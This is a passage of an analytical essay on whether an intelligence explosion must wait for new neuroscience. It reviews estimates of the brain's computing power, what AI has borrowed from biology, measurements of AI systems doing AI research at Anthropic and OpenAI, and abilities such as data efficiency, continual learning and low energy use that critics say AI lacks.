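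In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that figures like these don't constrain AI at all if its design is different from the brain's. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks the amount of computing a brain does is no better a guide to what AI needs, because the two use computing so differently. The requirement also falls as people find better methods, sometimes abruptly, whereas Cotra's projection assumes fairly smooth improvement. As an example of a forecast based on the brain, Yudkowsky cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010.

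The amount of computing a brain does is not the minimum a task requires. If someone takes a second to multiply two small numbers, and her brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, she has used a quadrillion operations on a multiplication that a chip does in one. Carlsmith says that none of his methods directly shows the smallest amount of computing that would be enough. Multiplication is an extreme case, and people may be much closer to the minimum at tasks the brain evolved to do.

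Estimates of the brain's computing power are more useful as evidence of what is possible. If a brain does its work with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then some procedure can produce human intelligence with that much computing power, and a machine with the same capacity could in principle run it. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't weaken this argument. But we can't use the argument to predict when AI will arrive, because people might first find a procedure that needs less computing, or might have fast enough machines for decades before they find any procedure that works.

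Dettmers had anticipated the reply that engineers might find better algorithms than the brain's, and called it "rather arrogant". He argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily, and that nobody can disprove a claim about algorithms that don't exist yet. He accepted that AI need not copy every detail of the brain, just as aeroplanes don't copy birds, and said the real question was which details it could leave out.

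Dettmers's point about feeding supports only the narrower claim that brains may be close to the best that living cells can do on 20 watts. Engineers can use more power, and their components switch millions of times faster than neurons. Dettmers also doesn't show that AI research needs everything a brain does, so brain-level computing does not yet pass the first part of Kokotajlo's test for properties that AI must share with brains.

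### Dettmers's case from the limits of hardware

About five years after his post, Dettmers went further in forum comments, writing that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat from its surface, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected at most another hundredfold improvement. He saw quantum computers as the only way around these limits, and thought AGI would never come if they failed.

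He also considered growing a brain from living material. He wrote that people would first have to understand the brain at the level of proteins, which he thought they probably never would, because their instruments are too large to measure so many tiny things packed so closely together. This very demanding form of the biological requirement applies only if AI must match the brain's computing and silicon can't supply it.

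His forecast depends heavily on his definition of AGI as a system that responds as a competent human would and makes no "silly" mistakes. He said that if a system could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average, his forecast would be close to that of another researcher in the discussion. He also allowed that machines might surpass people in many respects without being AGI. Human researchers make silly mistakes too, so an intelligence explosion would not have to wait for AGI as he defined it.

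In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers no longer relied on 10²¹ or any other estimate of the brain's computing. He argued that moving data to the processor now limits chips more than arithmetic does, and that graphics processors, the chips behind most AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he wrote, manufacturers had relied on one-time improvements, such as less precise arithmetic, and had run out of them. Because steady progress needs exponentially growing resources and chips were no longer improving, he thought scaling could continue for perhaps one or two more years.

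He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that a superintelligent machine would still face diminishing returns and could do little to improve chips or network designs that are already close to their physical limits. It would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier. This argument directly challenges the intelligence explosion, but it depends on computing power and the returns to research, so learning more about the brain would not settle it.

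A week later, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presented a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level software for AI chips. Fu thinks developers leave much of their chips' capacity unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain in performance. Together AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His claim is compatible with the limits Dettmers describes for the chips themselves, but if Fu is right, AI can keep improving for some time after the chips stop improving.

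Dettmers's own work shows how much software changes can improve a model's performance without a faster chip. In a January 2026 post, he describes a small language model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. When he made the surrounding software choose the closest real name, the model's score rose to 7%. Repairing a missing marker at the end of its commands raised the score to 14%, and further changes of this kind raised it to 24%, almost level with GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time. Dettmers would agree that such fixes run out, but an AI able to do AI research would take over the work of finding them.

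## What AI has taken from biology so far

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so we can check how much knowledge of the brain went into building them. If their main ideas came from recent, detailed neuroscience, developers may need more of it to go further. If the ideas were old and rough, or came from somewhere else, anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion must wait for biology has to explain why AI would start to depend on new neuroscience now.

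Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that brain science has driven AI and should continue to. Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and his co-authors reason that very few of the possible designs for a general intelligence would work, so engineers should study the brain, the only working example. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and show which existing ones deserve more effort. If a method performs poorly in machines but turns out to be central to the brain, better engineering will probably make it work.

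"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" (Hassabis et al., 2017) asks for much less biology than Allen and Greaves did. It calls for understanding the brain's algorithms, considers the physical mechanisms that carry them out less relevant, and describes biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

### Artificial neurons and networks that see

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either fires or doesn't, and showed that networks of such devices could do simple calculations. Physiologists had known for about thirty years that nerve fibres fire in this all-or-none way. A modern artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fire when the weighted total exceeds 1. If both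 weights are 0.6, it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If both weights are 1.2, either input is enough to make it fire, so it computes "or".

The 1943 framework describes real nervous systems poorly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb calling it "complete rubbish". One of his examples is a neuron in maggots that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the maggot stretches, which an on-off device can't do. Engineers have nevertheless built very capable machines on a model of the neuron that leaves out nearly everything a real neuron does.

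Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he publicised in 1958, added learning. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Rosenblatt's machine also learned by changing the strength of its connections, but it adjusted them according to whether its predictions were right. Hebb's proposal was still a conjecture, and physiologists did not clearly demonstrate a lasting strengthening of synapses in a mammal's brain until 1973. AI researchers were therefore using the most important idea they took from the brain before anyone had properly confirmed it in brains.

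Convolutional networks are the clearest example of AI borrowing from biology. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular place and angle, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Signals passed through layers of cells that picked out increasingly complex features. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network based on this arrangement in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012, more than fifty years after Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings, a much larger version won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

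The engineers borrowed the layers and the two kinds of cell but changed how the network stores what it learns. If every pixel in a 100-by-100-pixel image had its own connection to each of 10,000 units, the network would have 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional network instead slides one small filter over the whole image, and a 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights. The brain has no known way to copy one synapse's strength to thousands of others across the visual field.

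People can easily give the brain too much credit for such techniques in hindsight. Max pooling, a common step in these networks, keeps only the strongest response in each small region. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, whereas The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* links it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. The two articles also disagree about dropout, a method that switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues attribute it to the random firing of neurons, and the Transmitter article attributes it to the failure of synapses to transmit. If a technique resembles several things in the brain equally well, none of them can have been a very precise guide for engineers.

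### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The difficulty is that the reward may come long after the action that earned it. In temporal-difference learning, the system doesn't wait for the reward, but learns from the change between one prediction and the next. If *V* is the reward it expects from its present situation, *V′* is what it expects one step later, and *r* is any reward it receives in between, it updates its expectation by

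*V ← V + α(r + V′ − V)*

where *α* sets the speed of learning. Suppose an animal has learned that a light means food, so that the light has a value of 1. An experimenter now sounds a bell before the light and gives no food. When the light comes on, *V′* is 1 while *V*, the value of the bell, is still 0. With *α* at 0.1, the bell's value rises to 0.1, even though food has never followed it.

Ivan Pavlov described second-order conditioning in animals in the 1920s, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on such experiments when they developed their theory of learning around 1981. They used a fact about behaviour that biologists had known for more than half a century, and they did not need to understand the cells responsible. Temporal-difference methods later contributed to programs that played backgammon and Go at expert level.

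The connection with dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release, came later. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when the animal received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired in response to the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice did not arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the quantity in brackets behaves the same way. Engineers had worked out the algorithm first, and it helped neuroscientists interpret their recordings. This supports Hassabis and colleagues' claim that neuroscience can validate a method, but it is a poor example of AI having to wait for a discovery about the brain.

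Hassabis and colleagues make a stronger claim about experience replay, a technique DeepMind used in a program that learned to play Atari video games. They say it came directly from a theory of memory that James McClelland and colleagues published in 1995. In that theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays them during rest so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. DeepMind's program stored its experiences and trained on them again later, because a network that trains on consecutive moments of a game tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described and named experience replay in 1992, so the theory may have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique without being needed to invent it.

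The most detailed borrowing in their review is one of the most recent. Microscopists had watched single synapses in living mice and found that some connections grow during learning, stay enlarged for months and become harder to change. When experimenters erased these changes, the animals forgot what they had learned. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published a method that imitates this protection. After a network learns one task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task and resists changes to the important weights while the network learns the next one. This shows that findings about individual synapses can reach AI within a few years. However, the method has not become a standard part of training large language models.

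### Backpropagation and the transformer

Most current AI depends on backpropagation and the transformer, and neither owes much to neuroscience.

Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical in networks with many layers. To improve a network, a developer needs to know how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Testing the weights one at a time would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to work out each weight's effect on the error. This takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974, and a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made it widely known. Quanta Magazine says the idea "wasn't directly based in neuroscience". Neuroscientists still don't know whether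 brains do anything similar.

Neuroscientists did help backpropagation catch on. Most AI researchers at the time were building systems that manipulated symbols by logical rules. A group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists thought such systems were too brittle and, taking the brain as their guide, favoured large networks of simple units working in parallel. According to Hassabis and colleagues, this group was the first to see the importance of backpropagation for the study of intelligence.

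The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's large language models. Its central operation, attention, uses three lists of numbers that the network computes for each word, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the numbers in one word's query by the corresponding numbers in another word's key and adds up the products to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. In "the engine stopped because it overheated", a trained network can give "engine" a large weight when it processes "it". A passage of 1,000 words has a million pairs to score, and graphics processors can score them all at once.

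Hassabis and colleagues credit research on human attention with inspiring an earlier version of the transformer's attention mechanism, built for machine translation. But The Transmitter argues that the transformer's version is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention, since it measures relationships between words and involves no expectations or deliberate control. It also multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward for neurons to do. A transformer doesn't track time internally either, so it has to label each word with its position. The recurrent networks that developers gave up for transformers were more like the brain in this respect, because they carried information from one moment to the next, but transformers got better results.

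The transformer appeared a few weeks before Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable". So far the prediction looks wrong for language models. Quanta Magazine reports that the brain is not the main concern of most computer scientists, though some neuroscientists are still trying to improve AI by adding biology. Srikanth Ramaswamy's team, for example, found in preliminary work that networks learn better when their artificial neurons fire at different rates. Ramaswamy accepts that too much biological detail would require too much computing, and is looking for a "sweet spot".

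### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning from animal psychology, later wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an influential argument against building human insight into AI. He claims that over seventy years of research, general methods that use more computing have won by a large margin. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge about words and the vocal tract.

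Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps a system at first but later holds it back. It makes programs more complicated and harder to scale, while computing keeps getting cheaper. Eventually, a simpler method that searches or learns on a much larger scale overtakes them.

Like the gliders in Kokotajlo's flight example, backpropagation existed long before there was enough power to make full use of it. Quanta Magazine notes that networks had only about three layers in the 1990s and reached dozens or hundreds in the 2010s, once computer scientists could run many calculations in parallel.

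But more computing was not enough. Running Rosenblatt's perceptron on a modern supercomputer would not produce a chatbot, because a single layer of adjustable weights can't represent most of what a chatbot has to learn. Developers also needed backpropagation and better network designs. Sutton chose his own examples, and all of them are problems with a clear measure of success. His argument also assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper, which Dettmers now doubts.

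"The Bitter Lesson" objects mainly to programming in what people know about a subject or how they believe they think, though it is often cited against brain-inspired AI. Sutton wants developers to build in only general methods of discovery and let those methods handle the world's complexity. A learning procedure copied from the cortex would satisfy him if it kept improving with more computing. Supporters and critics of brain-inspired AI can both claim convolution as a success. Sutton lists it among the few notions that modern vision systems still build in, and it is the idea that Hubel and Wiesel most clearly influenced.

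In *AI and Neuroscience* (2017), Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick acknowledge the usual explanation for recent progress in AI, which is new statistical methods and faster computers. They present neuroscience as an overlooked contribution alongside these.

If brain science had stopped in 1970, AI engineers would still have had the all-or-none neuron, Hebb's proposal, the layers of the visual cortex and Pavlov's experiments. They would have lost the theory of hippocampal replay and the images of synapses in living mice, but not backpropagation or the transformer. If brain science had stopped in 1930, the loss might have been much greater, because it's unclear whether anyone would have tried to build intelligence from networks of simple units without the brain as an example. Some biological knowledge may therefore have been necessary for modern AI, but people have had that knowledge for decades,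 so needing it can't delay an intelligence explosion now.

### How much AI research AI now does

The models that came out of this history can do a good deal of AI research under supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the highest level the test could measure.

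In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research Claude does. The estimate uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

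The rise was steep, but the figure depends on a lot of judgement. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The 26% is a share of the work, which may be very different from a share of the progress. If Claude leads many routine tasks while people have the few ideas that matter, the figure could be accurate even though Claude has little effect on progress.

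OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

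Running time is easy to measure but doesn't show what the agents achieved. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

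METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to try to measure the overall pace, and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

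Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work in informal polls, where some estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Even if the answer of twelve were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.85 times faster.

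### Evidence that the loop is still weak

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

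Anthropic had reported a smaller speed-up, 1.7 times, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it included data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's models still contribute to research mainly as assistants, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

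In an intelligence explosion, each speed-up in progress has to cause another. A single lasting doubling of the pace, even if real, would only fit ten years of progress into five. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough. Before METR's report came out, Todd thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and some saw AI's part in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

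METR found no obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it says it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and is not confident in this conclusion.

Allen and Greaves thought in 2011 that software capable of starting an intelligence explosion would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since automated part of AI research, including running experiments, without a detailed account of the brain. The critics can point out that people still do the rest, which is mostly choosing the questions and judging the answers. The same methods may or may not extend to that work, but their failures so far don't show that what they lack has to come from neuroscience.

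## Abilities that AI may lack without more brain science

A critic can argue that an intelligence explosion has to wait for biology without claiming that AI needs a full account of the brain. The narrower claim is that present methods may automate much of AI research but will stall before automating all of it, because brains have some ability that these methods can't produce. To pass Kokotajlo's two-part test, the critic has to name an ability that AI research needs and that engineers won't soon reproduce without neuroscience. The usual candidates are learning from little data, learning continually and running on little energy.

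### The case for NeuroAI

Researchers who combine neuroscience with AI call their field NeuroAI. Zador, LeCun, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others made the best-known case for it in a 2022 white paper, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, published in a journal in 2023. They called neuroscience an essential driver of AI's past progress and asked for more basic research to speed up the next advances.

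The main proposal from Zador and his co-authors is an embodied Turing test, which compares an artificial animal's behaviour with that of a living one, much as Alan Turing's original test compares a machine's conversation with a person's. An artificial squirrel, for example, would have to climb, jump and recover from a slip about as well as a real squirrel. They wanted AI researchers to pay less attention to games and language and more to the abilities that all animals share after more than 500 million years of evolution.

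Such a test would expose weaknesses in AI, but AI research takes place on computers. A system that couldn't move through trees like a squirrel might still design a better training method. The test supports the claim that an intelligence explosion must wait for an understanding of biology only if research ability depends on a squirrel's skills, which seems doubtful now that language models have learned to program without a body.

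Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed a more demanding test in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A model must match the behaviour of a person or animal, and its internal activity must resemble brain activity about as closely as one individual's brain activity resembles another's. This test makes sense for scientists who want a model of the brain, but engineers have no reason to require it. Feather and colleagues also say that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

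The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* calls for a private research institute with at least $1 billion in initial funding. Its author, who managed a US government programme on mapping brain circuits, predicts that the institute could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, then use what it learns to improve the reasoning of language models. The article is a pitch for funding, so this timetable may be too optimistic. If it is right, though, AI's need for brain science is a poor reason to expect a long delay before an intelligence explosion.

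These proposals concern what neuroscience could add to AI, but people often treat them as evidence that AI can't advance without it. Suppose the remaining work would take twenty years without new brain science and ten years with it. Neuroscience would then be an excellent investment, but an intelligence explosion would not have to wait for it, because engineers would finish anyway. Critics also need to show that engineers working without neuroscience would fail, or would take so long that neuroscientists would find the answers first.

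### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun is more pessimistic about present methods than the white paper's call for investment suggests. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting large language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. The system could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. It would learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text.

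LeCun co-founded a company, AMI Labs, that has raised over $1 billion, so he has a commercial interest in being right. His claim is about human-level intelligence as a whole, not AI research. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he grants that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but considers them "completely useless" with real-world signals such as video from industrial sensors. AI research involves far more code than sensor video, so anyone who applies his argument to it has to explain why trouble with video would stop a system from improving training software.

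LeCun doesn't think AI has to wait for an explanation of the brain. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design that borrows from child development. One part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides what to pay attention to and which kind of learning to use. They describe the design as inspired by natural intelligence, "but not strictly bound to replicate it". Some of what they borrow is very simple. They say, for example, that a newborn's preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

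Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away. The technical obstacles they list are the need for fast and realistic simulators, good ways to measure learning, and enough computing power to optimise a system over millions of simulated lifetimes. None of these is a gap in our knowledge of the brain. Their forecast is a reason to expect a long wait for machines that learn as children do, but it gives little reason to think that the length of the wait depends on neuroscience.

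### Learning from less data

By the age of twelve, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A token is a little shorter than a word on average, so this is roughly 300,000 times as much language as the child heard. There is a similar gap in games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after studying about 18 years of human play and playing against itself for about 13,300 years, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year.

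These figures come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong essay arguing that most such comparisons are unfair. A person who learns a new game already knows a lot about the world. In a 2018 experiment that the essay describes, Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and spikes. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. An artificial agent that learned from scratch did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them.

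Children also receive much more than words. The essay estimates that each of the million fibres in an optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second, and that the second eye adds about 20% more information. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before turning twelve and so receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes. A text of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, allowing for the predictability of language. By this measure, the child has received fifteen times as much data as a language model trained on that text.

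Byrnes replied in the comments that people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else, even though he puts vision at more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. This is a strong objection to the idea that the quantity of visual data explains human ability. But by the same figures, a blind child would still receive up to 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of what is in the text. The gap between the child's data and the text could be from sevenfold to 300,000-fold, depending on whether we count all the senses or only words, and nobody knows how much of the sensory data helps a child learn to reason.

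The essay also points to the brain's size. It has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps fifteen times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger networks usually need less data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this effect for language models in 2022. Their formula for a model's error is

*L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the middle term. If the last two terms start out equal, removing one lets the other double without increasing the total error, so *D* can fall by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*β*. With *β* at about 0.28, the model needs about twelve times less data. A comment under *Scaling hypothesis 2*, another LessWrong post, likewise puts the saving at about tenfold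 and says that the gap to explain is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Size alone therefore can't close the larger estimates of the gap, unless brains follow a different formula from the one that fits language models.

Another possible explanation is that people practise in their heads. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then trains on imagined experience. EfficientZero V2, for instance, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score on 15 of them. It did very badly on some games that reward long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should still be counted. If a program needs 40 million games of chess to become an expert, he thinks that number matters even if the program played nearly all of them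 in its own simulation.

The essay and Byrnes agree that current AI lacks some useful algorithms, but disagree about how far those algorithms are from existing methods. Byrnes notes that no general learning program can spend eighteen years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. Nobody has run that experiment, so the number is only a guess.

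AI research depends less than driving does on the ability to learn from few examples. Small experiments take little time and compute, a program can often score the results, and a language model can learn an unfamiliar notation or software library from a single example or one reading of the manual. Data is scarce mainly at the largest scale, where a training run can take months and even a senior researcher sees few results. A machine that learned slowly from each run might choose the next one poorly. But developers can copy a trained model, so the learning has to happen only once. An AI that needs a hundred years of experience to learn what a person learns in one can still replace many people, if someone can collect or simulate that experience.

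Machine learning researchers are also finding ways to use data better without new discoveries about the brain. The essay describes work by Lee and colleagues, who first trained a network to predict patterns on a grid that changed according to hidden rules. The network then learned language about 1.5 times faster than one that started from scratch. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having twenty times more original text. Neither method comes close to closing a thousands-fold gap in data efficiency, but both are recent, and developers have had little reason to use less data while new text was easy to get.

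Neuroscience may suggest a better method, but its most obvious contribution, the brain's learning rule, might not be an improvement. That rule has to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with their neighbours. Computer chips don't have these limits, and the essay reports that biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation have not matched it on large AI models. Poor data efficiency is a real weakness of AI, but so far there is little evidence that only brain science can fix it.

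### Learning after training

A language model can use what is in its current context and save notes for later, but its weights normally stay fixed after release unless its developer trains it again. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", whereas children learn a whole language while already using what they know. They base this on how the systems work and don't quantify the gap, but they suggest measuring it by counting how many attempts people and machines need to learn an unfamiliar video game, or how many hours of speech they need to learn a language.

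"Essentially nothing" is too strong if learning within a context counts. Still, this ability is more plausibly necessary for AI research than data efficiency is. Over a project that lasts months, a researcher gradually develops a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and written notes may not capture it. A model that had only the notes could repeat mistakes that an experienced colleague would avoid without thinking.

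AI systems could get around this problem, though, by training their successors. Dupoux and colleagues say that current AI depends on human experts for its learning, because they collect the data, write the training recipes and build each new model. That work is AI research, and as AI systems take over more of it, they could use the records of their own experiments to prepare the next model's training. The series of models would then keep learning even though each released model stayed fixed.

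Byrnes doubts that this is an adequate substitute. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines an AI that has to run a restaurant. A developer might collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to train in, whereas a human owner just learns on the job. Byrnes points out that collecting the data is often slow, expensive or impossible. This is a good argument about restaurants, but AI companies can collect data about AI research much more easily, since they already store their code, experiments and results.

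Retraining might still be too slow for an explosion. A commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects developers to reach AGI by making language models much larger, but thinks that without a breakthrough in learning, this AGI will be "hobbled" because it would acquire deep new skills slowly, and so would not quickly lead to superintelligence. If so, a lack of continual learning would slow the explosion without preventing AI from taking over AI research.

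Engineers have several ideas for solving the problem. The essay predicts that a solution will combine model-based reinforcement learning with a way to compress what a model reads into its weights. Dupoux and colleagues cite recent methods that let models adapt while in use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system. Neuroscience could well help, as it did when DeepMind copied the way synapses protect old memories. But to show that neuroscience is necessary, a critic would have to show that all the other approaches will fail. So far, critics have only pointed out that those approaches haven't succeeded yet.

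### Running on less energy

Clusters of language models serve a great many users at once, so it is misleading to compare the megawatts they consume with the brain's 20 watts, as *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) does. According to the LessWrong essay on data efficiency, developers typically run a leading model on something like eight H200 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips use 5,600 watts, as much as 280 brains. If they handle a hundred conversations at the same time, each conversation uses 56 watts, or less than three brains. Developers don't publish how many conversations the chips actually handle at once, so the gap for the newest systems could be much larger or smaller.

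The gap in training energy is easier to estimate. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and drew 1,400 watts, including cooling and other equipment, the training used about 490 million kilowatt-hours, or over 90,000 times as much as the brain. But the developer uses this energy only once, however many copies of the model it runs.

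At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the eight chips use 56 cents of electricity an hour. This is far less than a researcher's wage, so an AI doesn't need the brain's efficiency to do research affordably. Inefficiency could still slow an intelligence explosion if power stations and data centres limited how many AI researchers could run at once. That would be part of the general limit on computing power, which people can raise by building more power stations or better chips.

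Overmann thinks that copying the brain more closely could bring AI's energy use down to a human level. He proposes a system in which only a few units are active at a time and computation happens inside the memory. He gives a short program for the core of his method and applies it to problems such as recognising handwritten digits, which are much simpler than AI research. His design also needs new hardware to work at a large scale. If it succeeds, it would show that a brain-like design can save energy, but it wouldn't show that AI has to wait for one.

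### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes agrees with the critics that current methods lack something that brains have. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that language models will never be able to start a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help, whatever developers add to them. People can do this, so some algorithm must be able to. He doesn't defend his claim about language models in the post, saying only that the answer should become clear quite soon.

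Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict each other, and nobody has turned one into a useful program. He argues that a computer running a complete and correct theory could see, talk and invent new sciences.

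Allen and Greaves could have accepted everything up to this point, but Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion. As in his reply to Dettmers, he argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, so researchers need to find only its main principles. He would count a machine as brain-like if it used these principles, even if its inventors found them without studying brains. He guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years but says nobody really knows.

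He also thinks that progress after the discovery would be much faster than most people expect. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but imitation makes it harder to get beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would come before the system could do anything impressive, and a method that could get it to human level would probably get it further.

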